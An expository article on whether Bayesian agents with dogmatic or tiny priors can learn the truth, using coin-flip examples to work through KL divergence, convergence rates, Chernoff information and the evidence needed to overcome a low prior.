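# Whether Bayesian agents with dogmatic priors can learn the truth, and how fast

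## What is a dogmatic prior, and what would count as learning the truth?

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly an agent ought to believe things and how its degrees of belief ought to change with evidence. It treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Before seeing the evidence, the agent divides a total probability of one among the hypotheses it takes seriously. This assignment is its prior, and the updated assignment after the evidence is its posterior. Here, a hypothesis is a probability distribution over possible observations, for instance "this coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, each flip independent of the others". The true distribution, written p*, is the one that actually generates the data, and it may be one the agent has never thought of.

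A dogmatic prior gives the truth, or everything near the truth, zero or almost zero probability. Econometricians use the phrase in this way. In *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) the dogmatic prior puts all its probability on one value of a parameter, zero, and the contrast is with a prior that centres on zero but leaves some probability everywhere else. (The AI researchers Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter gave the phrase a narrower meaning, for a prior under which an agent expects disaster if it departs from one course of action.)

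Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, and the usual complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, is that this means anything goes. One reply is that shared evidence will bring people's opinions together in the long run, and there are theorems that show this under certain conditions. The version due to Blackwell and Dubins, given in Liang (2022), *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, requires the two priors to agree about which sets of hypotheses have probability zero. A dogmatist and an open-minded person do not agree about that, so the theorem does not apply to them.

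### Why a zero never moves

Take two hypotheses A and B, and evidence E. Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E|A) / P(E|B)].

The odds on A against B after seeing E are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E under A divided by its probability under B. Suppose A gives heads probability 0.6 and B gives it 0.5. Each head multiplies the odds on A by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Natural logarithms are often easier to work with because they turn multiplication into addition. A head raises the log-odds by 0.182, a tail lowers them by 0.223, and the changes from independent pieces of evidence add.

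Now let the prior probability of A be zero. For a single hypothesis the rule reads

P(A|E) = P(A) × P(E|A) / P(E) = 0 × P(E|A) / P(E) = 0,

and this holds for any E with P(E) > 0, that is, for any evidence the agent thought possible. The proviso matters. If the agent gave E itself probability zero, the formula divides by zero and there is no posterior at all. Someone certain that a coin has two heads gets into this difficulty at the first tail. Someone certain that the coin is fair never does, because every finite run of heads and tails has some probability under a fair coin, and a thousand heads in a row will leave that person exactly where they began.

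A probability of one also stays at one. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the example of a person who is sure that Jupiter has no moons, and who may not bother to look through a telescope, or may look and dismiss the bright spots as an optical illusion. Bayes' rule makes these probabilities permanent, but other ways of revising probabilities need not. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016) sets probabilities on mathematical sentences roughly as a betting market sets prices. It would recover even if someone set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day.

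For agents who follow Bayes' rule, the standard advice is Cromwell's rule, which is to assign probability 0 or 1 only to what logic alone shows to be false or true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In *Making Decisions* (1991), Lindley advises leaving a
little probability, even just one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. If you give it probability 0, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese "will leave you unmoved".

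### Measuring how far a hypothesis is from the truth

Cromwell's rule concerns the prior alone. How much an agent can learn also depends on how easily the data tell one hypothesis from another, and the usual measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes x,

D(p||q) = Σ p(x) ln[ p(x) / q(x) ].

This is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of p over q, per observation, when p is true. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a coin with true bias 0.6 and the hypothesis that the bias is 0.5,

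D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.1094 − 0.0893 = 0.0201 nats per flip.

The two terms nearly cancel. Heads favour the truth and come up a little more often, but each tail counts slightly more against it than a head counts for it. As a result, an average flip moves the log odds toward the truth by only about a ninth as much as a single head does. These movements add up over many flips, so the odds themselves change exponentially.

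The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order of the arguments matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For 0.6 and 0.5 the difference is slight (the reverse figure is 0.0204), but it is large for a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. The divergence of the 0.99 hypothesis is 1.61 nats per flip when the coin is fair, while that of the fair hypothesis is only 0.64 when the coin has bias 0.99. This is because a fair coin often lands tails, and each tail lowers the log-likelihood of the 0.99 hypothesis by 3.9 nats relative to the fair hypothesis, whereas the fair hypothesis loses at most 0.68 nats on a flip, when the coin lands heads.

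If we raise the 0.99 to 1, the hypothesis gives tails zero probability, and its divergence from a fair coin is infinite. The first tail multiplies its odds by zero, which leaves it in the same position as a hypothesis that started with a prior of zero. If the coin instead has two heads, the fair hypothesis loses only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per flip.

### Four situations under one description

"Zero or almost zero probability on the truth" covers four situations, and they behave quite differently.

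The agent may give p* itself a tiny but positive probability, which game theorists call a grain of truth. A prior of one in a million puts the log-odds at about −13.8. Because this number is finite, evidence that raises the log-odds a little on average with each observation will eventually bring them above zero. Lindley asked only for a small positive probability like this in his moon example.

The agent may instead give the exact truth probability zero while giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small. The textbook example is a uniform prior over the possible biases of a coin. The probability that the bias lies between a and b is then b − a, so the probability that it is exactly 0.6 is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Under any real-valued prior, at most ten biases can each have probability one tenth or more, at most a million can each have a millionth or more, and so on. So only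 countably many biases can have positive probability, but there are uncountably many between 0 and 1. No real-valued prior can therefore satisfy Cromwell's rule if the rule applies to each single bias. Philosophers call a close relative of this rule Regularity. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (Lin 2025) rejects Regularity for real-valued probabilities because it would forbid one of the most common priors in statistics.

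An agent with the uniform prior can learn the truth because the truth lies in the prior's support, the set of hypotheses all of whose neighbourhoods have positive prior probability. The same can happen when the truth is a different kind of object from the agent's hypotheses. In *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026), the hypotheses are mixtures of decision trees, while the true regression function need only be continuous and is generally not a tree. The prior still gives positive probability to trees arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence, and the posterior concentrates around the truth. The paper calls this misspecification, but the word is more useful if it applies only to priors whose support excludes the truth.

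A third and much worse case is a prior that puts zero probability on a whole neighbourhood of the truth. Suppose the agent is certain that the coin does not favour heads and spreads its prior evenly between 0 and 0.5, while the true bias is 0.6. No hypothesis within 0.1 of the truth has any probability, and by the one-line argument above none ever will. Under conditions set out in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), the posterior gathers near the KL minimisers, the hypotheses in the support with the smallest divergence from p*, which here means near 0.5. Economists who study learning usually credit the basic result to Berk (1966), as in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026).

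Some philosophers would give the exact truth an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. This satisfies Regularity, but as Lin points out, the probability may remain infinitesimal after any finite amount of evidence.

### Three things "learning the truth" can mean

Statisticians' standard for learning the truth is consistency, which means that for any distance, however small, the posterior probability of everything further than that from the truth goes to zero. They don't require the posterior probability of the true hypothesis to go to one, because that is too strict for the uniform prior, under which a coin's exact bias always has probability zero. The uniform prior easily meets the consistency standard. After 1,000 flips with 600 heads, the probability that the bias lies between 0.55 and 0.65 has risen from 0.1 to about 0.999.

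Under a consistency theorem going back to Doob in 1949, the posterior concentrates around the true value if different hypotheses always imply different distributions of data, except perhaps when the true value belongs to a set with prior probability zero. Liang warns that this exception is less harmless than it looks. It depends on the agent's own prior, so the theorem guarantees very little when that prior is dogmatic. For example, if an agent puts all its prior on the value 0, every other value falls within the exception, so the theorem holds trivially and the agent learns nothing.

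Under a different standard, the agent only needs its forecasts to come to match the real chances. Its predictive distribution is the average of its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current probabilities. Liang uses a coin to distinguish learning the bias from assigning the right probabilities to future flips. In the example with 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the uniform prior yields a probability of 601/1002, or just under 0.6, for heads on the next flip. If the true bias is 0.6, this forecast is nearly perfect, even though the hypothesis "exactly 0.6" has probability zero.

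The agent may instead want only the right answer to a particular question. Lin understands truth in inquiry as the true answer to the question one is pursuing, and answering "are all ravens black?" does not require a full distribution over the colours of birds. By this standard, an agent can succeed even if all its hypotheses are false. Suppose a coin's true bias towards heads is 0.6 and the agent allows only 0.3 and 0.7. The KL divergences are 0.192 and 0.023 nats, so the agent becomes practically certain of 0.7. Its forecasts stay wrong by 0.1, but it correctly concludes that the coin favours heads. Replacing 0.3 with 0.5, which is closer to the true bias, leads the agent to conclude wrongly that the coin is fair, because the divergence for 0.5 is 0.0201 nats, slightly smaller than for 0.7.

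So a misspecified prior may lead to a right answer only by luck. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the best-fitting member of a wrong model usually has no real-life interpretation, though it sometimes gets certain features of the true distribution right. Even then, ranges to which the agent assigns 95 per cent probability may contain the true value far more or less often than 95 per cent of the time.

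Whether a dogmatic prior prevents learning therefore depends on both which of the four situations the agent is in and which of the three standards it has to meet. The uniform prior does well on consistency and forecasts but fails completely on the question of whether the coin is exactly fair. The probability of "yes" starts at zero and stays there even if the coin is fair. This violates a condition Lin adopts from Shimony (1970), that for each competing answer, some possible evidence should be able to raise its probability above one half. An agent who cares about exact fairness can easily avoid this problem by assigning positive probability to a bias of exactly 0.5 and spreading the rest over the other biases.

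## Why do beliefs change exponentially, at a rate set by KL divergence?

If an agent gives the truth a tiny but positive prior probability and its observations are independent, we can use Bayes' rule to derive in a few lines how fast it learns the truth.

Let a and b be two hypotheses with positive prior probability, each of which treats the observations x₁, x₂, … as independent. Applying the odds form of Bayes' rule once per observation and taking logarithms gives

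ln[ P(a|x₁…xₙ) / P(b|x₁…xₙ) ] = ln[ P(a) / P(b) ] + Σ ln[ a(xᵢ) / b(xᵢ) ].

The prior appears once, and each observation adds one term. If the observations really are independent draws from p*, the strong law of large numbers applies to these terms. On every run of data, outside a set of runs with total probability zero, the average of the first n terms tends to their mean under p*. Dividing the whole equation by n also shrinks the prior term towards zero, which leaves

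(1/n) × (log-odds on a against b) → Σ p*(x) ln[ a(x) / b(x) ].

To bring in KL divergence, Liang divides both likelihoods by p*(x). The ratio stays the same, but the logarithm now splits into ln[p*(x)/b(x)] minus ln[p*(x)/a(x)], and the means of these two parts under p* are the two divergences. Therefore

(1/n) × (log-odds on a against b) → D(p*||b) − D(p*||a).

Each observation adds a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a roughly constant factor, so the odds change exponentially. After n observations, the odds on a against b are, very roughly, the prior odds times exp(n[D(p*||b) − D(p*||a)]). This argument requires both divergences to be finite, and for dependent data it requires a stronger theorem than the ordinary law of large numbers.

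The prior does not affect the rate. *Bayes' rule & KL divergence*, an online chapter of Bayes, Bits & Brains, describes a detective who must decide whether a coin is fair or lands heads only a quarter of the time. One bit of evidence doubles the odds. If the coin is biased, the detective gains 0.19 bits per flip on average, whether the starting odds were 1:2 or 1000:1.

The true hypothesis gains on a false one even though both give the observed data a vanishing probability, because beliefs depend on the ratio of the two probabilities. In a typical run of 1,000 flips of a coin with bias 0.6, the exact sequence has probability about e⁻⁶⁷³ under the true hypothesis and e⁻⁶⁹³ under the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Most of that improbability comes from the randomness of the coin (its entropy, 0.673 nats per flip), which lowers both probabilities equally and cancels in the ratio, leaving a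 difference of 20 nats. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, removes the entropy in another way, by computing the probability of the counts of each outcome, in any order, under a hypothesis. The logarithm of that probability, divided by the number of observations, tends to minus the KL divergence.

### Excess divergence

A hypothesis loses probability exponentially, at a rate equal to its excess divergence. This is the amount by which its KL divergence from the truth, p*, exceeds the smallest divergence of any hypothesis in the support. If the support contains p*, that smallest divergence is zero, so the rate is the hypothesis's full KL divergence. The rate is lower when the support leaves out p*, because even the closest hypothesis then has a positive divergence, which is subtracted.

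The odds on a false hypothesis can fall much more slowly when the agent has ruled out the truth. Suppose again that a coin has bias 0.6 and the agent allows only 0.5 and 0.7. Their divergences are 0.0201 and 0.0226 nats, so the log-odds on 0.7 against 0.5 fall by an average of 0.0024 nats per flip, about a ninth of 0.7's own divergence. Over 1,000 flips they fall by 2.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 13. If the agent started with equal odds, 0.7 is still more probable than 0.5 in about 44 per cent of runs. If the agent had also given some probability to 0.6, the log-odds on 0.7 against 0.6 would fall by an average of 0.0226 nats per flip.

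Liang considers a similar case in which a signal takes one of its two values two thirds of the time, but the agent allows only 4/5 or 1/2 as the probability of that value. Liang gives the divergences in base-ten logarithms, as 0.021 and 0.025. The exponential formula needs them in nats, which makes them 0.049 and 0.057. The hypothesis of 1/2 therefore loses probability at a rate of 0.008 nats per signal, which is the difference between the two divergences and about a seventh of its own.

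*Asymptotic equivalence of empirical likelihood and Bayesian MAP* (2009) gives the same rule for sets of hypotheses. The posterior probability of a set decays at a rate equal to the smallest value of −Σ p*(x) ln q(x) in the set, minus the smallest value in the entire support. This sum equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p*. The entropy is the same for every q, so it cancels, and the rate is again the excess divergence.

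*Learning without recall in directed circles and rooted trees* (2016) shows that when an agent considers finitely many hypotheses, including the truth, the false hypothesis closest to the truth determines how fast the total probability on false hypotheses shrinks. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the agent allows 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The agent soon all but rules out 0.3, whose log-odds against the truth fall by an average of 0.192 nats per flip. Nearly all the remaining doubt then concerns 0.5, whose log-odds fall about a tenth as fast.

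### A coin with bias 0.6

The law describes a long-run average, and chance matters a good deal over shorter runs. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the agent compares the hypotheses 0.6 and 0.5. A head changes the log-odds by +0.182 and a tail by −0.223, a difference of 0.405. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the standard deviation of one flip is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.490. The standard deviation of the evidence from one flip is therefore 0.405 × 0.490 = 0.199 nats, about ten times its mean of 0.0201.

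The mean grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so the mean eventually wins. With equal prior odds, the figures are:

| Flips | Expected log-odds on 0.6 | Standard deviation | Odds at the expected value | Runs in which 0.5 is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 to 1 | 18% |
| 500 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 24,000 to 1 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 560 million to 1 | 0.074% |

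After 100 flips, the mean is only about as large as the standard deviation, and nearly one agent in five considers the wrong hypothesis more likely than the right one. By 1,000 flips such agents are rare. The odds are still hard to predict, though, because the range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from about a million to one to 300 billion to one. The law fixes only the long-run value of the log-odds divided by n.

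For this reason, a claim that beliefs converge exponentially can be weaker than it sounds. *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference* (2022) follows the usual convention, under which exponential convergence refers to the exponent and requires no uniform bound on the constant in front of it. A run that begins with a long stretch of tails may have a huge constant, but its long-run rate is the same as that of other runs.

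### Typical runs and the average over runs

Those unlucky runs have a surprisingly strong effect on averages. Consider the odds on the false hypothesis, 0.5, against the true one. A head multiplies them by 0.5/0.6 and a tail by 0.5/0.4. The average factor is

0.6 × (0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × (0.5/0.4) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

These odds fall exponentially on almost every run, but their average over all runs never falls, because a few runs in which the odds have risen enormously offset the rest.

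The posterior probability of the false hypothesis cannot exceed one, so rare runs cannot raise its average to the same extent, and the average does fall, but slowly. After 1,000 flips, with equal priors, the typical posterior probability of the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.5 is about 2 in a billion, while the average over runs is about 1 in 900. Runs with 565 heads or fewer make up only 1.3 per cent of all runs but account for about 98 per cent of that average.

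The average falls at a rate set by a trade-off between how rare a run is and how badly it misleads. Ignoring factors that change slowly with n, a coin with bias 0.6 produces a fraction q of heads with probability exp(−n D(q||0.6)), where D(q||0.6) is the divergence between coins with biases q and 0.6. After such a run, the odds on 0.5 against 0.6 are exp(−n[D(q||0.5) − D(q||0.6)]). If these odds are small, they nearly equal the posterior probability that the bias is 0.5, and multiplying by the probability of the run gives exp(−n D(q||0.5)). If they are large, that posterior probability is close to one, and the product is about exp(−n D(q||0.6)). In both cases, the larger of the two divergences determines the run's contribution to the average.

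Typical runs, with q near 0.6, contribute about exp(−0.0201n). Runs with q near 0.55 are less common but more misleading, and they contribute about exp(−0.0051n), which is far more when n is large. The biggest contribution comes from q = 0.5503, where the two divergences are equal. Their common value is the Chernoff information between the hypotheses.

The general definition is

C(a,b) = −min ln Σ a(x)ˢ b(x)¹⁻ˢ, with the minimum over s between 0 and 1.

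The minimising s also identifies the most troublesome kind of data, which has a distribution proportional to a(x)ˢ b(x)¹⁻ˢ. *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) explains that this distribution is equally far from a and b in KL divergence, at a distance of C(a,b). For the two coins, it is a coin with bias 0.5503. Chernoff information is symmetric between the hypotheses and never larger than either KL divergence between them, so the average never falls faster than the typical run.

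Herman Chernoff introduced the quantity in 1952 to bound the Bayes error, according to *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2022). The Bayes error is the probability, averaged over the prior, that someone who always picks the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability is wrong. It has the same exponent as the expected posterior of the false hypothesis. For any positive numbers u and v, uv/(u + v) lies between half the smaller number and the smaller number itself. If u and v are each hypothesis's prior times its likelihood, summing over all possible data shows that P(a) times the expected posterior of b when a is true lies between half the Bayes error and the full Bayes error. After 1,000 flips in the example, the Bayes error is about 0.0007, and half the expected posterior is about 0.00055.

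In *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026) recount Chernoff's result that the exponent of this error does not depend on the prior, and Efron and Truax's 1968 result that the error also has a factor proportional to 1/√n. Both the exponent and the factor are visible in the last column of the table, where the share of misled runs falls about 18-fold between 500 and 1,000 flips. The exponential term, exp(500 × 0.0051), accounts for a factor of nearly 13, and the 1/√n term accounts for the remaining factor of √2. Datta and colleagues also consider two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart. The Chernoff information is δ²/8, exactly a quarter of the KL divergence of δ²/2. The ratio for the two coins is very close to this.

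With more than two hypotheses, the pair that is hardest to tell apart sets the error exponent. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) states that, for any finite number of hypotheses, the exponent is the smallest Chernoff information between any two of them, again regardless of the prior.

The two rates are compatible. At flip 1,000, about one run in 1,350 favours the wrong hypothesis, but fewer than one in a hundred of those runs still favours it at flip 2,000. The KL rate describes what a single agent will see if it keeps collecting data. The Chernoff rate is more useful to someone planning an experiment of fixed length who wants to know how likely the result is to favour the wrong hypothesis.

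### How often strong evidence misleads

A run that barely favours the wrong hypothesis does little harm if the agent notices how weak the evidence is. Statisticians therefore reserve the term "misleading evidence" for strong evidence for the wrong hypothesis, meaning a likelihood ratio above some threshold k. The probability of such evidence is at most 1/k, because the likelihood ratio for the wrong hypothesis is never negative and, as computed above, averages one over all runs. If it exceeded k in more than a fraction 1/k of runs, its average would be greater than one.

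The bound holds even if the experimenter checks the ratio after every observation, indefinitely, hoping to stop at a favourable moment. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) states this result and gives a tighter bound for a large sample of fixed size, where the probability of misleading evidence is at most about Φ(−√(2 ln k)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For k = 8 this is 2 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent from the simple bound. The coin example is close to this worst case at 100 flips, when 1.7 per cent of runs favour the fair coin by at least eight to one. With more flips, the probability falls towards zero exponentially, at a rate given by the Chernoff information for any fixed k.

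### Infinitely many hypotheses

So far the law has covered one pair of hypotheses at a time. It extends to any finite number of pairs, since the agent can wait until it holds for all of them. With infinitely many hypotheses there may be no such time, because some hypotheses may still fit the data by luck, however much data the agent has.

In an extreme example of what can go wrong, a coin is fair and an agent gives that hypothesis probability one half. The agent spreads the other half evenly over all infinite sequences of heads and tails, treating each as the hypothesis that exactly this sequence will occur. Each of these hypotheses has infinite divergence from the truth, and it takes two flips on average to refute it. But after n flips, a fraction 1/2ⁿ of them still match the data. Those gave the data probability one, while the fair-coin hypothesis gave it probability 1/2ⁿ. The odds between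 the fair coin and the whole collection therefore stay even for ever.

A proof that covers a whole collection must rule this out. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), the hope is that the slowest-shrinking likelihood will dominate an integral over many exponentially shrinking ones, so that the posterior probability of a set depends on the smallest divergence rate within it. Proving this requires assumptions about how the data-generating process fits the hypotheses and the prior. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) obtains its rates of posterior concentration by restricting the parameters to a bounded region and keeping the prior density there between two positive limits.

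In the common case where there are finitely many possible outcomes, the likelihood of any hypothesis that treats observations as independent depends only on how often each outcome has occurred. As those frequencies converge, the average log-likelihood ratios between the truth and all such hypotheses converge together. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) bounds how far these averages can be from their limits when the truth and every hypothesis give each outcome at least some probability c > 0. The difference is at most ln(1/c) times the total error in the observed frequencies. For coins with biases between 0.01 and 0.99, ln(1/c) is 4.6. If a coin with bias 0.6 gives 620 heads in 1,000 flips, the frequencies of heads and tails are each off by 0.02, so the average log-likelihood ratio for every hypothesis is within 4.6 × 0.04 = 0.18 nats per flip of its limit.

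No single exponential rate covers all the false hypotheses when some are arbitrarily close to the truth. Suppose a coin's true bias is 0.6 and the prior on its bias is uniform. The probability that the bias is at most 0.5 falls at 0.0201 nats per flip, the same rate as for 0.5 itself, but the probability density at 0.6001 falls almost imperceptibly relative to the density at 0.6. *The Asymptotic Cost of Complexity* (2024) studies this slower learning in infinite state spaces and proposes a different measure of its efficiency.

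An agent learns much more slowly when it compares "exactly 0.6" with "some other bias, all equally likely" than when it compares 0.6 with 0.5. A theorem of Dawid's that Datta and colleagues reproduce implies that when the bias really is 0.6, the log-odds on the exact value in the first comparison grow only like ½ ln n, where n is the number of flips. If 600 of 1,000 flips are heads, the odds on 0.6 rise by a factor of about 26 in the first comparison and 560 million in the second.

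## How much evidence does it take to overcome a tiny prior?

If the truth starts with a tiny but positive probability, we can estimate how long it takes to recover from the rate at which its log-odds grow. Let O be the prior odds against the truth and in favour of a rival hypothesis, T the odds on the truth that the agent wants to reach, and D the rival's KL divergence from the truth. The log-odds on the truth start at −ln O and rise by D per observation on average, so they reach ln T after about

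n ≈ (ln O + ln T) / D

observations. If the agent only wants even odds, T is one, ln T is zero, and the wait is ln O divided by D. For a coin whose true bias is 0.6, the formula gives these figures:

| Prior odds against 0.6 | Flips to even odds, rival 0.5 | Flips to 99 to 1, rival 0.5 | Flips to even odds, rival 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 343 | 571 | 33,300 |
| 1 million to 1 | 686 | 914 | 66,700 |
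| 1 trillion to 1 | 1,372 | 1,600 | 133,300 |

Raising the prior odds against the truth from a million to one to a trillion to one squares them but only doubles the wait for even odds. If a coin's true bias is 0.6, moving the rival hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.59 makes the wait 97 times longer. For hypotheses close to the truth, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap (for a coin with bias p, it is about the squared gap divided by 2p(1 − p)), so a gap ten times smaller takes nearly a hundred times as much evidence. An agent ruling out 0.5 would need prior odds of about 10⁵⁸³ to one against the truth to wait as long as an agent ruling out 0.59 who starts at a million to one.

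The amount of evidence needed depends on the logarithm of the prior but is inversely proportional to the rival's divergence, D, so a better experiment can help far more than a more generous prior. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a home test for COVID-19 that comes out positive for 94 per cent of symptomatic people who have the disease and 2 per cent of those who don't. Each positive result multiplies the odds on disease by 47, so four of them would overcome prior odds of a million to one if the errors were independent, which they may well not be. If the patient doesn't have COVID-19 but has something else that sets off the test as reliably as the virus does, D is zero and repeating the test will never move the odds from their prior value. The same is true of any two hypotheses that make the same predictions.

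With more than two hypotheses, the strongest rival to the truth is the one for which the formula gives the longest wait, which may not be the one with the highest prior probability. Suppose a coin's true probability of heads is 0.6, and the agent assigns prior probabilities of one in a million to 0.6, one in a million to 0.59, and the rest to 0.5. The odds on 0.6 against 0.5 reach 99 to 1 after about 914 flips, but the odds on 0.6 against 0.59 take about 22,200 flips to reach the same level.

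These figures also assume an average run of flips. After 686 flips, an agent who started at a million to one against 0.6 has expected log-odds of zero between 0.6 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 5.2, so about half of such agents still favour 0.5, the wrong hypothesis. It takes about 1,260 flips for 95 per cent of them to favour 0.6.

### Many rivals at once

The evidence needed also grows logarithmically when a whole range of hypotheses starts with a low prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a random sample of American households in which 62 per cent have a dog, and asks how probable it is that the true proportion is within 2.5 percentage points of that figure. Let K be an upper limit on how many times more probable the prior makes any single proportion outside that range than any single proportion inside it. With K at 1,000, a sample of 6,400 households makes the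 probability at least 0.964. With K at ten million, 12,800 households make it at least 0.946, so doubling the sample roughly makes up for a K 10,000 times larger. Widening the range to 5 points either side cuts the sample needed for K = 1,000 to a quarter, 1,600 households, as we would expect if divergence grows with the square of the gap.

This calculation needs a finite K, so it offers nothing to an agent who gives every proportion inside the range zero probability.

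A low prior can also rise for reasons other than new data of the same kind. In the first half of the twentieth century, geologists already knew that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, that their rock strata match, and that the same extinct land and freshwater species had lived on both. This evidence was much more likely if the continents had once been joined than if they had always been where they are. Most geologists still dismissed continental drift until the 1960s, apparently because they knew of no plausible way for a continent to move across the ocean floor. They changed their minds once there was a credible account of convection and some evidence for it. In the formula, the new mechanism made O small enough for the evidence they already had to suffice. This reconstruction is only qualitative, because nobody had precise likelihoods.

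### Guarantees for finite evidence

The philosopher James Hawthorne's Likelihood Ratio Convergence Theorem puts a lower bound on the probability that a given amount of evidence will favour the truth strongly enough to overcome a tiny prior. This gives an upper bound on the probability that an agent is unlucky, which the waiting-time formula does not provide. An earlier version (2004) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Inductive Logic* states the theorem in two parts, one for false hypotheses that rule out something that can actually happen and one for those that don't.

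The first part is the Falsification Theorem. Suppose that m of the experiments could each refute the false hypothesis outright, because the true hypothesis gives a probability of at least δ to outcomes that the false one treats as impossible. Suppose also that, under each hypothesis, the results are independent. The false hypothesis survives only if all m experiments fail to produce such an outcome, and each fails with probability at most 1 − δ. The probability of refutation is therefore at least

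1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ.

With 19 experiments and δ = 0.10 this is 0.865, and with 44 it is 0.99. For example, suppose one theory says that protons very occasionally decay and another says that they never do. If the first theory is true, physicists who watch trillions of protons for long enough will almost surely see a decay, and a single decay would refute the second.

The size of the prior makes no difference here, because a refuted hypothesis has probability zero whether it started at even odds or at a trillion to one in its favor. Its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, so the waiting-time formula would give a wait of zero, which is too short. The agent has to wait for a refuting outcome, which takes 1/δ experiments on average if each experiment has a chance of exactly δ of producing one.

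Most statistical hypotheses rule nothing out, and the second part of Hawthorne's result, the Probabilistic Refutation Theorem, applies to these. It uses the expected quality of information (EQI) of an experiment, which is KL divergence in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a flip of the coin with bias 0.6 has an EQI of 0.029 bits against the hypothesis that it is fair.

Write L for the probability of the evidence under the false hypothesis divided by its probability under the true one, and Q for the average EQI of the n experiments. For any positive ε below one, the theorem states that

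P(L < ε) > 1 − (log γ)² / ( n × [Q + (log ε)/n]² ).

The results must again be independent under each hypothesis. Every outcome that is possible under the true hypothesis must be at least γ times as probable under the false one, which limits how strongly any single outcome can count against the false hypothesis. γ must be below 1/e², or about 0.135. There must also be enough evidence for Q to exceed −(log ε)/n. This is the waiting-time formula in another form, since it requires n to be greater than log(1/ε) divided by the divergence.

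The bound is valid but very loose. To overcome prior odds of a million to one, the agent needs L to fall below one in a million. For the coins with biases 0.6 and 0.5, the theorem guarantees this with probability 0.95 only after about 199,000 flips, although about 1,260 are enough. The formula resembles Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean, but it uses (log γ)² in place of the variance of the evidence from one observation. For these coins, the actual variance is about a hundredth of (log γ)². Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, allows γ to be as large as 1/3, which lowers the number of flips to about 61,000. He describes the bound as a worst case and expects the real probability to be much higher for most pairs of hypotheses.

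For two particular hypotheses, we can calculate the probability directly and do not need the theorem. The theorem is useful because it is more general. It allows every experiment to be different, as is usual in science, provided the average EQI does not sink towards zero. The proof does not use priors, so agents may even revise theirs along the way, as long as they do not push the truth's prior towards zero too quickly. For the two coins, they would be doing so if they cut the prior odds on 0.6 by more than about 2 per cent per flip, since the evidence from an average flip raises the odds by about that much.

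### Priors that no finite evidence can overcome

An infinitesimal prior can behave differently from a tiny one, as Lin shows with an example about ravens. A scientist asks whether all ravens are black, and assumes that if they are not, a raven of another colour will turn up eventually. The first non-black raven has a prior probability of 1/2 of being the first raven observed, 1/4 of being the second, 1/8 of being the third, and so on. The hypothesis that all ravens are black gets an infinitesimal probability, ι.

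After n black ravens, the remaining possibilities in which a later raven isn't black have a total prior probability of 1/2ⁿ. The odds on "all black" are therefore ι × 2ⁿ and double with each black raven. If ι were one in a million, 20 black ravens would bring the odds to about even, and if it were one in a trillion, 40 would. But if ι is infinitesimal, ι × 2ⁿ is infinitesimal for every finite n. The odds can't reach even one in a thousand, for example, because ι would have to be at least 1/(1,000 × 2ⁿ), and an infinitesimal is smaller than every positive real number. Each black raven supports the hypothesis, but no finite number of them can make its probability more than infinitesimal.

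The amount of evidence needed depends on the rival hypotheses as well as on the prior. At each stage of Lin's example, infinitely many rivals survive, and together they still have an ordinary positive probability. Suppose instead that the scientist was sure that any exception would appear among the first ten ravens. Ten black ravens would then refute every rival, and the probability of "all black" would jump from an infinitesimal to one. If the prior had been exactly zero, the same ten ravens would have had probability zero, and the posterior would be undefined under Bayes' rule. So an agent with an infinitesimal prior can learn the truth, but only if the evidence rules out practically everything else.

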